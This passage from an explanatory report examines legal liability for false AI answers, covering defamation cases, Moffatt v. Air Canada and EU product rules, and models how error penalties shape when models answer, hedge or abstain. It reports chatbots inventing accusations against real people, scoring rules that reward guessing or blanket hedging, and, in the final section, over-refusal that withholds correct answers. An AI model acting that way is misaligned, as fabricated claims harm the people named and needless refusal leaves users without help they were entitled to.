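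She would usually have to prove fault as well. There are three main standards:

- **Strict liability** requires no fault. A careful company is liable just as a careless one is.
- **Negligence** means that the company did not take the care a reasonable company in its position would have taken.
- **Actual malice** means that the company knew the statement was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the plaintiff need not prove ill will.

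In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains when each standard applies in the United States. A public figure must prove actual malice. A private person must prove at least negligence, plus actual harm, if the statement concerns a matter of public interest. Strict liability is possible for purely private matters, but almost every state requires negligence there too. Pellow is a private person and bridge safety is a public matter, so she would need to prove negligence and the loss of her contract.

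Section 230, a 1996 US statute, normally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a consensus, which Volokh shares, that this immunity does not cover AI output, because the program generates the text itself.

### The warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters is a radio host and a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT falsely told him that someone had accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Cason rejected his claim without a trial, on three grounds that Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

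For one ground, Cason considered whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output to state "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him of this in its disclaimers. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT also gave him more specific warnings that it could not open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was a hallucination. Cason concluded that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed it without checking, and that Riehl had not believed it.

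Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done instead.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information. Cason instead counted the warnings as evidence against malice, along with OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors. OpenAI's expert had called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters had not rebutted this.

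The last ground was harm. Walters conceded that he had suffered none.

The case is therefore a poor test of how far a disclaimer alone protects a company. A general notice, two specific warnings and a well-informed reader all favoured OpenAI, and Walters would have lost on fault and harm anyway. The city official in Pellow's case might be new to chatbots, see only a line of small print, and act on the answer the same day. Goldman observes that if disclaimers alone defeated liability, lawsuits of this kind would end. He also points out that measuring care by industry standards favours OpenAI, which largely sets them. *Defamation and AI*, from the lawyers' podcast Law, disrupted, suggests that the reasoning about warnings may be vulnerable on appeal.

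Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim for damages. It sued Google in March 2025 after Google's AI generated a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), Wolf River can prove that it lost contracts as a result. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will not have to prove actual malice to recover for that loss.

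### Why a general warning may not be enough

Traditional libel law gives disclaimers much less weight than Cason did. Volokh argues in *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* that users who accept a chatbot's terms may give up their own right to sue, but cannot give up Pellow's. A warning also doesn't stop an accusation from being a factual claim. A newspaper that calls a man a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, let alone by printing a general warning on its front page. Someone who passes on a rumour is liable even if she calls it a rumour. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, she can be liable even if she says she doesn't believe it.

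The exceptions are narrow. Some courts protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. A person may also warn a friend or relative about a rumour that affects them. Labelling a text as fiction or parody may avoid liability, because it removes the factual claim. But as Volokh notes, AI companies advertise their products as generally reliable, and calling the output fiction would hurt their business.

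Volokh, in *The First Stab Theory*, describes what may be the best argument for immunity, that a chatbot's answer is a tentative first step in the user's own research. This fits Riehl, who checked the answer, but not the city official, who did no further research. If the FTC's figure for how often consumers accept AI output unchecked is right, most users are like the official.

### What happens after a complaint

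Volokh thinks plaintiffs are most likely to prove actual malice if they have already complained to the company. The people who design a chatbot don't know what it will say about Pellow, but the company learns of the false accusation once she reports it and points out that no record supports it. The company could then add the accusation to a list and have a filter check the model's output against it. If it did nothing and the chatbot repeated the claim, the company would be acting knowingly or recklessly. Volokh compares this to a bookshop, which becomes liable for a libellous book once someone tells it what the book contains.

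Such a filter would block some harmless sentences about Pellow and miss some rephrased accusations. Volokh would require companies to take only reasonable steps, and would not make them investigate genuine disputes, such as when a credible source made the accusation and its subject denies it.

The *Starbuck* case may test this theory. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between August 14 and October 17 that year, including that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not claim that any of them is true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, and Adams refused on July 24, 2026.

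Adams's decision does not settle whether the AI output was false or whether Google is liable. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question.

Starbuck had complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He also sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they identified. But they might have described the same accusations and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing,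 and that would be evidence of actual malice.

To win at trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence about the state of mind of particular people at Google. Google objected that its lawyers are not the engineers who control the output. Adams left that question for discovery, when the parties obtain evidence from each other.

Google also relied on its disclaimers and on *Walters*. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers at this stage because she could not tell how prominent they were, what they said, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them. She pointed out that Cason had ruled in *Walters* after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl had read. A company that relies on a warning may therefore have to prove that the relevant users received it. Delaware also does not require proof that a recipient believed the accusation, so Riehl's disbelief might have mattered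 less there.

Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He says it admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while asking the court to believe it. Adams let both allegations stand because the system might track its users and understand its own design. The admissions are weak evidence because both could be hallucinations. Discovery should show whether Google has any record of the number of users.

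### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has gone further and ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publisher in AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the publisher, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and advised readers on how to resist its demands for payment. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked web pages made.

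The publisher and a subsidiary applied to Munich's regional court for an injunction. The court granted most of it on May 28, 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26), with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It applied a provision of the German Civil Code that requires a person who causes an unlawful interference to stop it, whether or not they were at fault. This strict liability covers only orders to stop, and damages would normally require intent or negligence.

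Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content. In Germany, search engines have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The court replied that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had reworded and restructured the material and added claims that the sources did not contain. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publisher would have nobody to sue over them.

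Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule when people read only a newspaper's headlines. The overview was a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

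The court considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained on February 2. Google's email address for complaints referred them to an online form, which they used, but a similar overview appeared on February 10. The court held that after a complaint Google must compare the overview with its sources, even if the violation is not obvious. The publishers could not rely on the GDPR because they are companies.

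The decision is a preliminary injunction. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on June 12 that it was not final and that Google would appeal. Other German courts have been more cautious:

- In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview. As PPC Land (2026) recounts, the court found that the text was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could be liable for an overview that was.
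- On June 1, 2026, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it held that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites.

The Berlin case involved different laws, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. But the courts disagree about what an ordinary user takes a summary to be, and the value of a warning also depends on how the user understands the summary.

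### Hedged accusations and opinions

The Munich overviews contained some hedging. One had a heading about the "alleged" scam, and another said there were "indications" of fraud. The court prohibited Google from stating even that such indications existed.

German law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims, and a conclusion that the average reader recognises as conjecture generally counts as an opinion. LG München I classified the charge of dubious business practices as an opinion. Google still lost, because the opinion rested mainly on a claimed connection to other companies, which the court had to treat as false. The court also gave the opinion less weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

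American law reaches a similar result. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt every statement labelled an opinion from defamation law, because "in my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied. A speaker is safe saying "I think Pellow's bridge is ugly", which no evidence could prove false, but not "I think Pellow falsified the tests", because test records could show whether she did. In a similar example from Volokh, someone says he recalls that a woman was convicted of embezzlement but adds that he may be misremembering, which could also be libellous.

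A hedge can still protect a company better than a general disclaimer. A court interprets a hedge as part of the statement, and everyone who reads the whole claim sees it, so the company does not have to prove separately who received a warning. A hedge also shows readers which claim to doubt. ChatGPT's remark that it could not open the complaint, for example, gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust the summary.

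But even a perfectly calibrated hedge may not prevent the damage. Suppose the chatbot says there is a 15% chance that Pellow falsified safety tests, which is exactly what its evidence supports. The answer meets the standard of calibrated honesty, but few cities would hire an engineer if they believed it. If she falsified nothing, a court could still find the statement defamatory.

### Users who rely on a false answer

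A user harmed by a false answer may have seen the warning, and may even have agreed to it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim in British Columbia, is the best-known example. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. Its chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt did not read the page, and Air Canada refused the refund.

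Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers (2024) decided in his favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

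The link to the correct rule did not protect Air Canada. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal reasoned that a customer need not check one part of a company's website against another. This resembles the Munich court's answer to Google, but the case for Moffatt was stronger because the airline wrote the rule and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against it. OpenAI cannot do the same for every subject ChatGPT might discuss. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but the tribunal found that it had not proven this defence (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The decision therefore leaves open how much a clear, specific warning beside the answer would have helped. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

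The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets some users claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving fault if a defect in its product causes harm. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A contract cannot exclude this liability, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, according to the directive's preamble.

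The directive covers only these harms to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It would not compensate Moffatt for his fare, Pellow for her reputation or the Munich publishers for lost business, though national law might.

A user who took an overdose because a chatbot stated the wrong maximum dose would have suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers. But the claim could still fail because, according to the preamble, information is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed harmful health advice. The user would have to argue that the fault lay in the software that generated the advice, and it is unclear whether courts will accept this.

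### Could a low confidence score prove fault?

A developer can estimate and record a model's confidence in an answer. Suppose the log shows that the chatbot had 15% confidence in the accusation against Pellow but stated it as fact. None of the decisions in these cases depended on such a record, so its legal value can only be inferred from the general standards.

The score alone would probably not prove actual malice. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a reckless publisher is one who in fact had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. Adams notes that a plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. If the score sits in a log that no employee has read, it doesn't show that any of them had doubts.

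The evidence is stronger if employees made decisions based on such scores. For example, if a company's tests showed that about 85 of every 100 accusations at this confidence level were false, and its managers chose to display them without qualification because users dislike hedging, Pellow could identify people who knew what they were releasing. The company would reply that in *Walters*, knowing that a model makes mistakes did not amount to knowing that a particular answer was probably false. The log would weaken that reply because it concerns the particular answer.

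Negligence would be easier to prove. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, Volokh suggests that a private plaintiff could sue a company for carelessly designing or operating its program, much as people sue the makers of dangerous products. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. Pellow could argue that a more careful company would have used the score to withhold or qualify the accusation, but she would first have to show that the scores were reasonably well calibrated.

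Companies have a reason not to record a model's confidence, since the scores could be used as evidence against them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. A company that never measured confidence would have no scores to disclose, but a plaintiff could argue that failing to measure it was itself negligent. Records can also help a company's defense. In *Walters*, OpenAI benefited from proof of its efforts to reduce errors.

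## Which answers does each kind of rule reward?

A court that penalises every false statement and an official who sets a minimum test score both want accuracy, but they reward different behaviour. To predict the difference, we can treat each rule as a set of payoffs to the company behind the model when the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. The company's best response is the answering policy with the highest average payoff.

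### The threshold for answering

Suppose a company gains 1 point when its model answers correctly, loses c points when it answers wrongly, and gets 0 when it abstains. If the model's probability of being correct is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is better than the 0 for abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the confidence threshold is 75%. At 80% confidence, an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. The threshold is zero if there is no penalty for errors, 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 99.

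The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on machines that recognise patterns. Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that Chow's version sets a fixed penalty for each rejection, and the machine should reject a case when the expected penalty for an error is higher than that. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer corresponds to a rejection penalty of one quarter of the error penalty in Chow's version.

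In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to language models and also express it as a reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 70% confident in another 30, and 30% confident in the remaining 30. If it answers every question, it gets on average 38, 21 and 9 right in the three groups, for a total of 68 right and 32 wrong. The table shows how four policies score under different penalties.

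| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 | **68** | 36 | −28 | −220 |
| Answer above 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 | 59 | **48** | 26 | −40 |
| Answer above 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | **32** | **20** |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should answer every question if the penalty for an error is below about 0.43 points. Between 0.43 and 2.33, it should skip the 30% group, and between 2.33 and 19, it should answer only the 40 questions on which its confidence is very high. Above 19, it should answer none.

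These results depend on calibration. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong. If the model had 95% confidence in the answers it gets right only 70% of the time, then with a penalty of 9 it would answer 70 questions and score −40, while answering none would score 0. The model must also act on its estimates. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that small open models barely responded to a threshold stated in the prompt.

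### Five rules and their best responses

Few real rules set a penalty per error. The next table shows how a company would respond to five simplified rules if it wanted as many correct answers as each rule allows. The last row adds a penalty of 3 per error, because without one the company would answer everything and the cap on refusals would have no effect.

| Rule | Best response | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
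|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any falsehood, with a prohibitive penalty | Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Score for correct answers, out of all questions | Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| At most 10% errors among the answers given | Answer the 95% group and ten of the 70% group | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Full defence for anyone who attaches a disclaimer | Answer everything, with the same warning each time | 68 | 32 | 0 |
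| Penalty of 3 per error and a 5% cap on refusals | Answer all but five of the 30% group | 66.5 | 28.5 | 5 |

**A ban on any falsehood** rewards over-refusal. Even if the model answers only the 40 questions on which it is 95% sure, it has a 13% chance of getting them all right (0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times). China's draft rules of April 2023 came close to such a ban. But if the fine for a falsehood is modest, the ban works like any other penalty per error, and the model should still answer when its confidence is above the corresponding threshold.

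A model can also reduce its risk of stating a falsehood by being vague. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the bluff "September 30" with the safer "Sometime in autumn". A model might be only 20% confident in any one university for Ruth Pellow's doctorate but 90% confident that she earned it in Britain. Answering "in Britain" is honest, but a rule that only counts falsehoods gives the model no reason to be more specific when it can.

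**A score for correct answers out of all questions** gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing on the 30% group adds nine correct answers with no penalty for the wrong ones, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would raise the expected score. The US Department of Energy tells its officials to set minimum accuracy thresholds but doesn't specify how to count abstentions. If an official demanded 65 correct answers out of 100, the model would fail if it answered only the questions it had more than a 50% chance of getting right. To pass, it would have to guess on at least 20 of the 30 questions it would probably get wrong. If the official counted only the answers given, the model could abstain on all 30 and pass with 84%.

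**A limit on errors per answer given** lets a company offset doubtful answers with confident ones. The 40 answers in the 95% group contain two errors on average, half of what a 10% limit allows. The company can therefore add ten answers from the 70% group, each with a 30% risk of error. Under a 20% limit, it could answer all 70 questions above 50% confidence and six from the 30% group, even though most of those six would be wrong.

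Chance makes such a limit stricter in practice. If the model gives those 50 answers, it has about a 38% chance of making more than five errors and exceeding the 10% limit. If it gives only the 40 safest answers, its chance of exceeding the limit is about 5%. A company that would lose a contract over one bad test would probably choose the 40. The limit also doesn't reward answering, so a company with no other reason to answer could comply by having its model decline every question.

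**A complete defence for anyone who attaches a disclaimer** reduces the penalty to zero, so the company should let the model answer everything. The same warning then appears under 68 correct answers and 32 wrong ones. A partial defence lowers the threshold for answering. If a wrong answer loses 3 points but the disclaimer defeats half of all claims, the expected penalty is 1.5 points and the threshold falls from 75% to 60%, low enough to include the 70% group. The court in *Walters* gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight, while the Munich court gave Google little credit for what users supposedly know about AI, so companies may face different thresholds in the two countries.

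**A cap on refusals** forces the model to answer 95 questions. It should use its five abstentions on questions in the 30% group, but it must still answer the other 25 and gets 17.5 of them wrong on average. With a penalty of 3 per error, the company scores −19, compared with 32 if the model could abstain freely. The harm depends on the test questions, though. China's TC260-003 applies its 5% limit to questions that a model ought to answer, and if the model were 95% confident on all of them, the cap would not force it to guess.

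Franc and colleagues proved that three of these approaches (a penalty for errors and abstentions, a limit on errors per answer, and a minimum coverage) lead to the same kind of policy. In each case, the model should rank questions by their risk of error, answer those below some cutoff and abstain on those above it. If several questions fall exactly at the cutoff, it may have to choose among them at random, as with the ten answers from the 70% group. If the model's risk estimates are accurate, the choice among these rules changes how many questions it should answer but not how it should rank them.

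### Rules that excuse hedged errors

Suppose the model can also hedge, rather than only answer flatly or abstain. A flat error loses 3 points, but a hedged error loses none because the law excuses it. A correct hedged answer earns 0.9 points instead of 1 because users like it slightly less than a flat one. At 95% confidence, a flat answer earns 0.80 points on average and a hedged one 0.855. The model therefore scores best by hedging all 100 answers, even the 40 it is nearly sure about. Readers could no longer tell those answers from the guesses, so the hedge would be no more informative than a disclaimer.

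The result changes if hedged errors still cost something. Let a correct hedged answer earn 0.7 points and a wrong one lose 0.5:

| Confidence | Flat answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | Flat answer |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0 | Hedge |
| 30% | −1.80 | −0.14 | 0 | Abstain |

This is what a model with calibrated honesty would do. The payoffs also follow OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, but so would payoffs that deduct only 0.01 points for a hedged error and give 0.9 for a correct hedged answer. Under those payoffs, the model would score best by hedging every answer.

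### Scoring the stated confidence

A threshold determines when a model should answer, but not how confident it should sound. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an unhedged answer is the best choice at both 76% and 99% confidence, so the user cannot tell the two apart. A proper scoring rule addresses this by scoring the model's stated confidence.

The Brier score is a common example. If the model states confidence q, its loss is (1 − q)² when the answer is correct and q² when it is wrong, and a lower loss is better. Suppose the model's true chance of being correct is 70%:

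| Stated confidence | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any true probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the confidence the model reports. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as the gap between them widens, so the honest report is best.

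Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential. If the loss were the gap itself, an honest report of 70% would lose 0.42 points on average, and a claim of certainty would lose only 0.30. The model would then do best by claiming certainty about anything it rated more likely than not.

The Brier score also rewards a model for assigning higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. In the 100-question example, honest reports of 95%, 70% and 30% give an average loss of 0.145. Reporting 68% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, because 68 of the answers are correct, but the average loss would be about 0.218. Reporting 100% every time would give an average loss of 0.32.

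Moon describes proper scoring rules as mixtures of threshold scores. Suppose a model must state its confidence before the penalty for errors is drawn at random, and a program then gives the model's answer if the stated confidence exceeds the resulting threshold. If the model exaggerates its confidence, the program will sometimes answer when it should have abstained, and if the model understates it, the program will sometimes withhold answers worth giving. The Brier score averages over all such thresholds, so only an honest report is right for every penalty.

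However, a model can have a good Brier score without being useful. A model that gave only wrong answers, with 0% confidence in each, would have a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, and add that it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore warnings of low confidence. A rule based on a proper score would still need a separate reward for correct answers.

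### Why a model that always answers must sometimes err

A calibrated model that is less than 100% confident on some questions will get some of them wrong if it answers them all. Two theoretical results show why the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, cannot remove this uncertainty for some kinds of fact. Researchers call the model produced by this stage a base model.

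Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch on a particular Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from other facts. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

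The terms have the following meanings:

- The **hallucination rate** is the probability that the model generates a false claim of this kind.
- The **monofact rate** is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training documents, n.
- **Miscalibration** measures how far the model's probabilities for claims differ from how often those claims occur in real text. It is a different measure from the calibration of stated confidence.
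- The **ratio of facts to possible hallucinations** is usually tiny, because for every true account of a lunch there are a great many plausible false ones.
- The **last term** allows for chance in the choice of training text, and shrinks as n grows.

For example, suppose the monofact rate is 20%, miscalibration is 1%, each fact has a million possible falsehoods, and the training text has a billion documents. The hallucination rate must then be at least about 19%.

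The proof uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many more are probably missing from it, and the share seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new text will contain an unseen fact. A base model that imitates real text well must therefore assign about that much total probability to unseen claims. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

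Kalai and Vempala assumed ideal conditions: error-free training text, at most one such fact per document, no prompt, and no clues that make one unseen claim more likely than another. They concede that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower in the real world, where these conditions do not hold. They also showed that the general bound cannot be made much stronger, because a simple, nearly calibrated program can keep its hallucination rate at or below the monofact rate. The argument does not cover arithmetic or facts that training text often repeats.

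Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to other kinds of error, and to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. For a model without prompts, they proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the base model generates an error. The misclassification rate is based on a hypothetical test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are randomly chosen errors. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements sorted wrongly. The next term is the ratio of plausible valid statements to plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the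 model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and the usual training objective tends to make it small. If δ and the ratio are both negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of the statements must generate errors at least 20% of the time.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a bound much like the earlier one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, minus small corrections. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that later experiments largely support this relationship. Models rarely name the wrong capital of a country, because the training text repeats each capital many times. But they do invent books and articles, even though most real titles appear in several places. The researchers suggest this is because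 neural networks store such lists less reliably than databases do.

A model can avoid both results by abstaining. In the 2025 analysis, "I don't know" is a valid response, so a model that always said it would make no errors. But the training text usually gives an answer, so the model would imitate it very poorly and δ would be large. A base model cannot abstain that often and still predict text well, though later training can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. OpenAI, where several of the researchers work, also states in its article *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

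A developer can therefore satisfy a ban on falsehood by having its model answer fewer questions, but may be unable to satisfy both the ban and a tight cap on refusals. Web search reduces this conflict, since a model that finds the staff directory can answer the question about Ruth Pellow's doctorate. It does not remove the conflict, because some birthdays are not listed anywhere.

### What the payoff model leaves out

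Using a single penalty c means assuming that every error carries the same penalty. This is a reasonable starting point under strict liability because, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, the court ignores how careful the defendant was. Under negligence, the company is penalized only for careless errors. Suppose a court considers it reasonable for a model to answer above 60% confidence. The company then receives no penalty for the 11 errors it makes by answering the 95% and 70% groups, even if the penalty for a careless error is 100 points. The threshold depends on what the court considers reasonable care, not on the size of the penalty. If nobody knows what the court will consider reasonable, a cautious company may set its threshold much higher.

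*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that courts may also reduce damages when the plaintiff was partly at fault. If a user is 40% at fault for not checking an answer, a penalty of 3 falls to 1.8 and the threshold falls to about 64%. The company could then profit from answering questions in the 70% group.

The harm done by a wrong answer also varies from question to question. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating how much weight a lift can carry does more damage than inventing the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student to study. A model might reasonably need 99% confidence to state the maximum dose of a medicine but only 50% to suggest the author of a half-remembered poem. With one threshold for both, it would either state doses without enough confidence or withhold useful guesses about poems. Nobody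 knows how much harm every kind of error would do. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting how often a classifier abstains instead of estimating these harms, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

Most errors never lead to a payment. If a company pays for only one error in 20, a penalty of 60 points has the same average effect as a penalty of 3 points on every error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider of a defective model, which lowers the expected penalty further. Enforcement is also one-sided. Pellow can sue over a false accusation, but a user who is told "I don't know" usually has no claim, even if the model could have helped.

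The company may pay for abstentions in another way, by losing customers. If each abstention costs a points, the threshold becomes

p > (c − a) / (1 + c).

When an error loses 3 points, deducting 1 point for each abstention lowers the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 50%. If an abstention loses as many points as an error, the model should always answer. A strict law can therefore have little effect on a company whose users dislike refusals, while a company that earns little from factual questions may refuse them even under a mild law.

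Finally, the 100-question example treats the model's knowledge as fixed, although liability is partly meant to make companies improve their products. Suppose a developer could raise the model's confidence and success rate on the 70% group to 95%. With no penalty for errors, this would add 7.5 points to its score. With a penalty of 3, it would add 24 points, because the model would now gain by answering 30 questions it had previously skipped. With a penalty above 19, it would add nothing, because the model would still score best by skipping them. The incentive to improve the model also depends on which company pays for errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If only the business that deploys a chatbot pays for its errors, that business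 can make the chatbot refuse more questions, but it may be unable to retrain the underlying model.

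## Do penalties for wrong answers make models refuse too much?

In the payoff model, the company picks a confidence threshold and its language model applies it exactly. Real language models are much less precise. Researchers have tried stating a penalty for errors in the prompt and training models with one. A stated penalty often changes little, so the model still answers too often, but a small change in wording can make it decline nearly every question. Training works better, but a heavy penalty removes many correct answers along with the errors.

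### Counting the correct answers that a model withholds

A model that declines 60 of 100 questions may be withholding 60 errors or 60 correct answers. To find out, a tester needs to know what the model would have said. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, first let a model answer or say "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" they ask for its best guess anyway. All their questions have known answers, unlike those in AbstentionBench, a test built on unanswerable questions. They then calculate two rates:

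- **Errors caught:** the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld.
- **Correct answers kept:** the share of would-be correct answers that it gave.

A model that declined 60% of questions at random would avoid 60% of its errors and keep 40% of its correct answers, and these two percentages add up to 100%. A total above 100% means the model is more likely to decline questions it would get wrong than questions it would get right.

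Even a perfectly calibrated model loses correct answers when it abstains. In the 100-question example, a model that answers only above 90% confidence avoids 30 of its 32 errors but keeps only 38 of its 68 correct answers. If the penalty for an error is 9 points, losing the other 30 correct answers is justified, because the model cannot distinguish them from errors made at similar confidence. If the penalty is 1 point, the model should also answer the questions on which it is 70% confident, and withholding the 21 correct answers among them is over-refusal. The forced guesses show how many correct answers a policy loses, but whether that is too many depends on the penalty.

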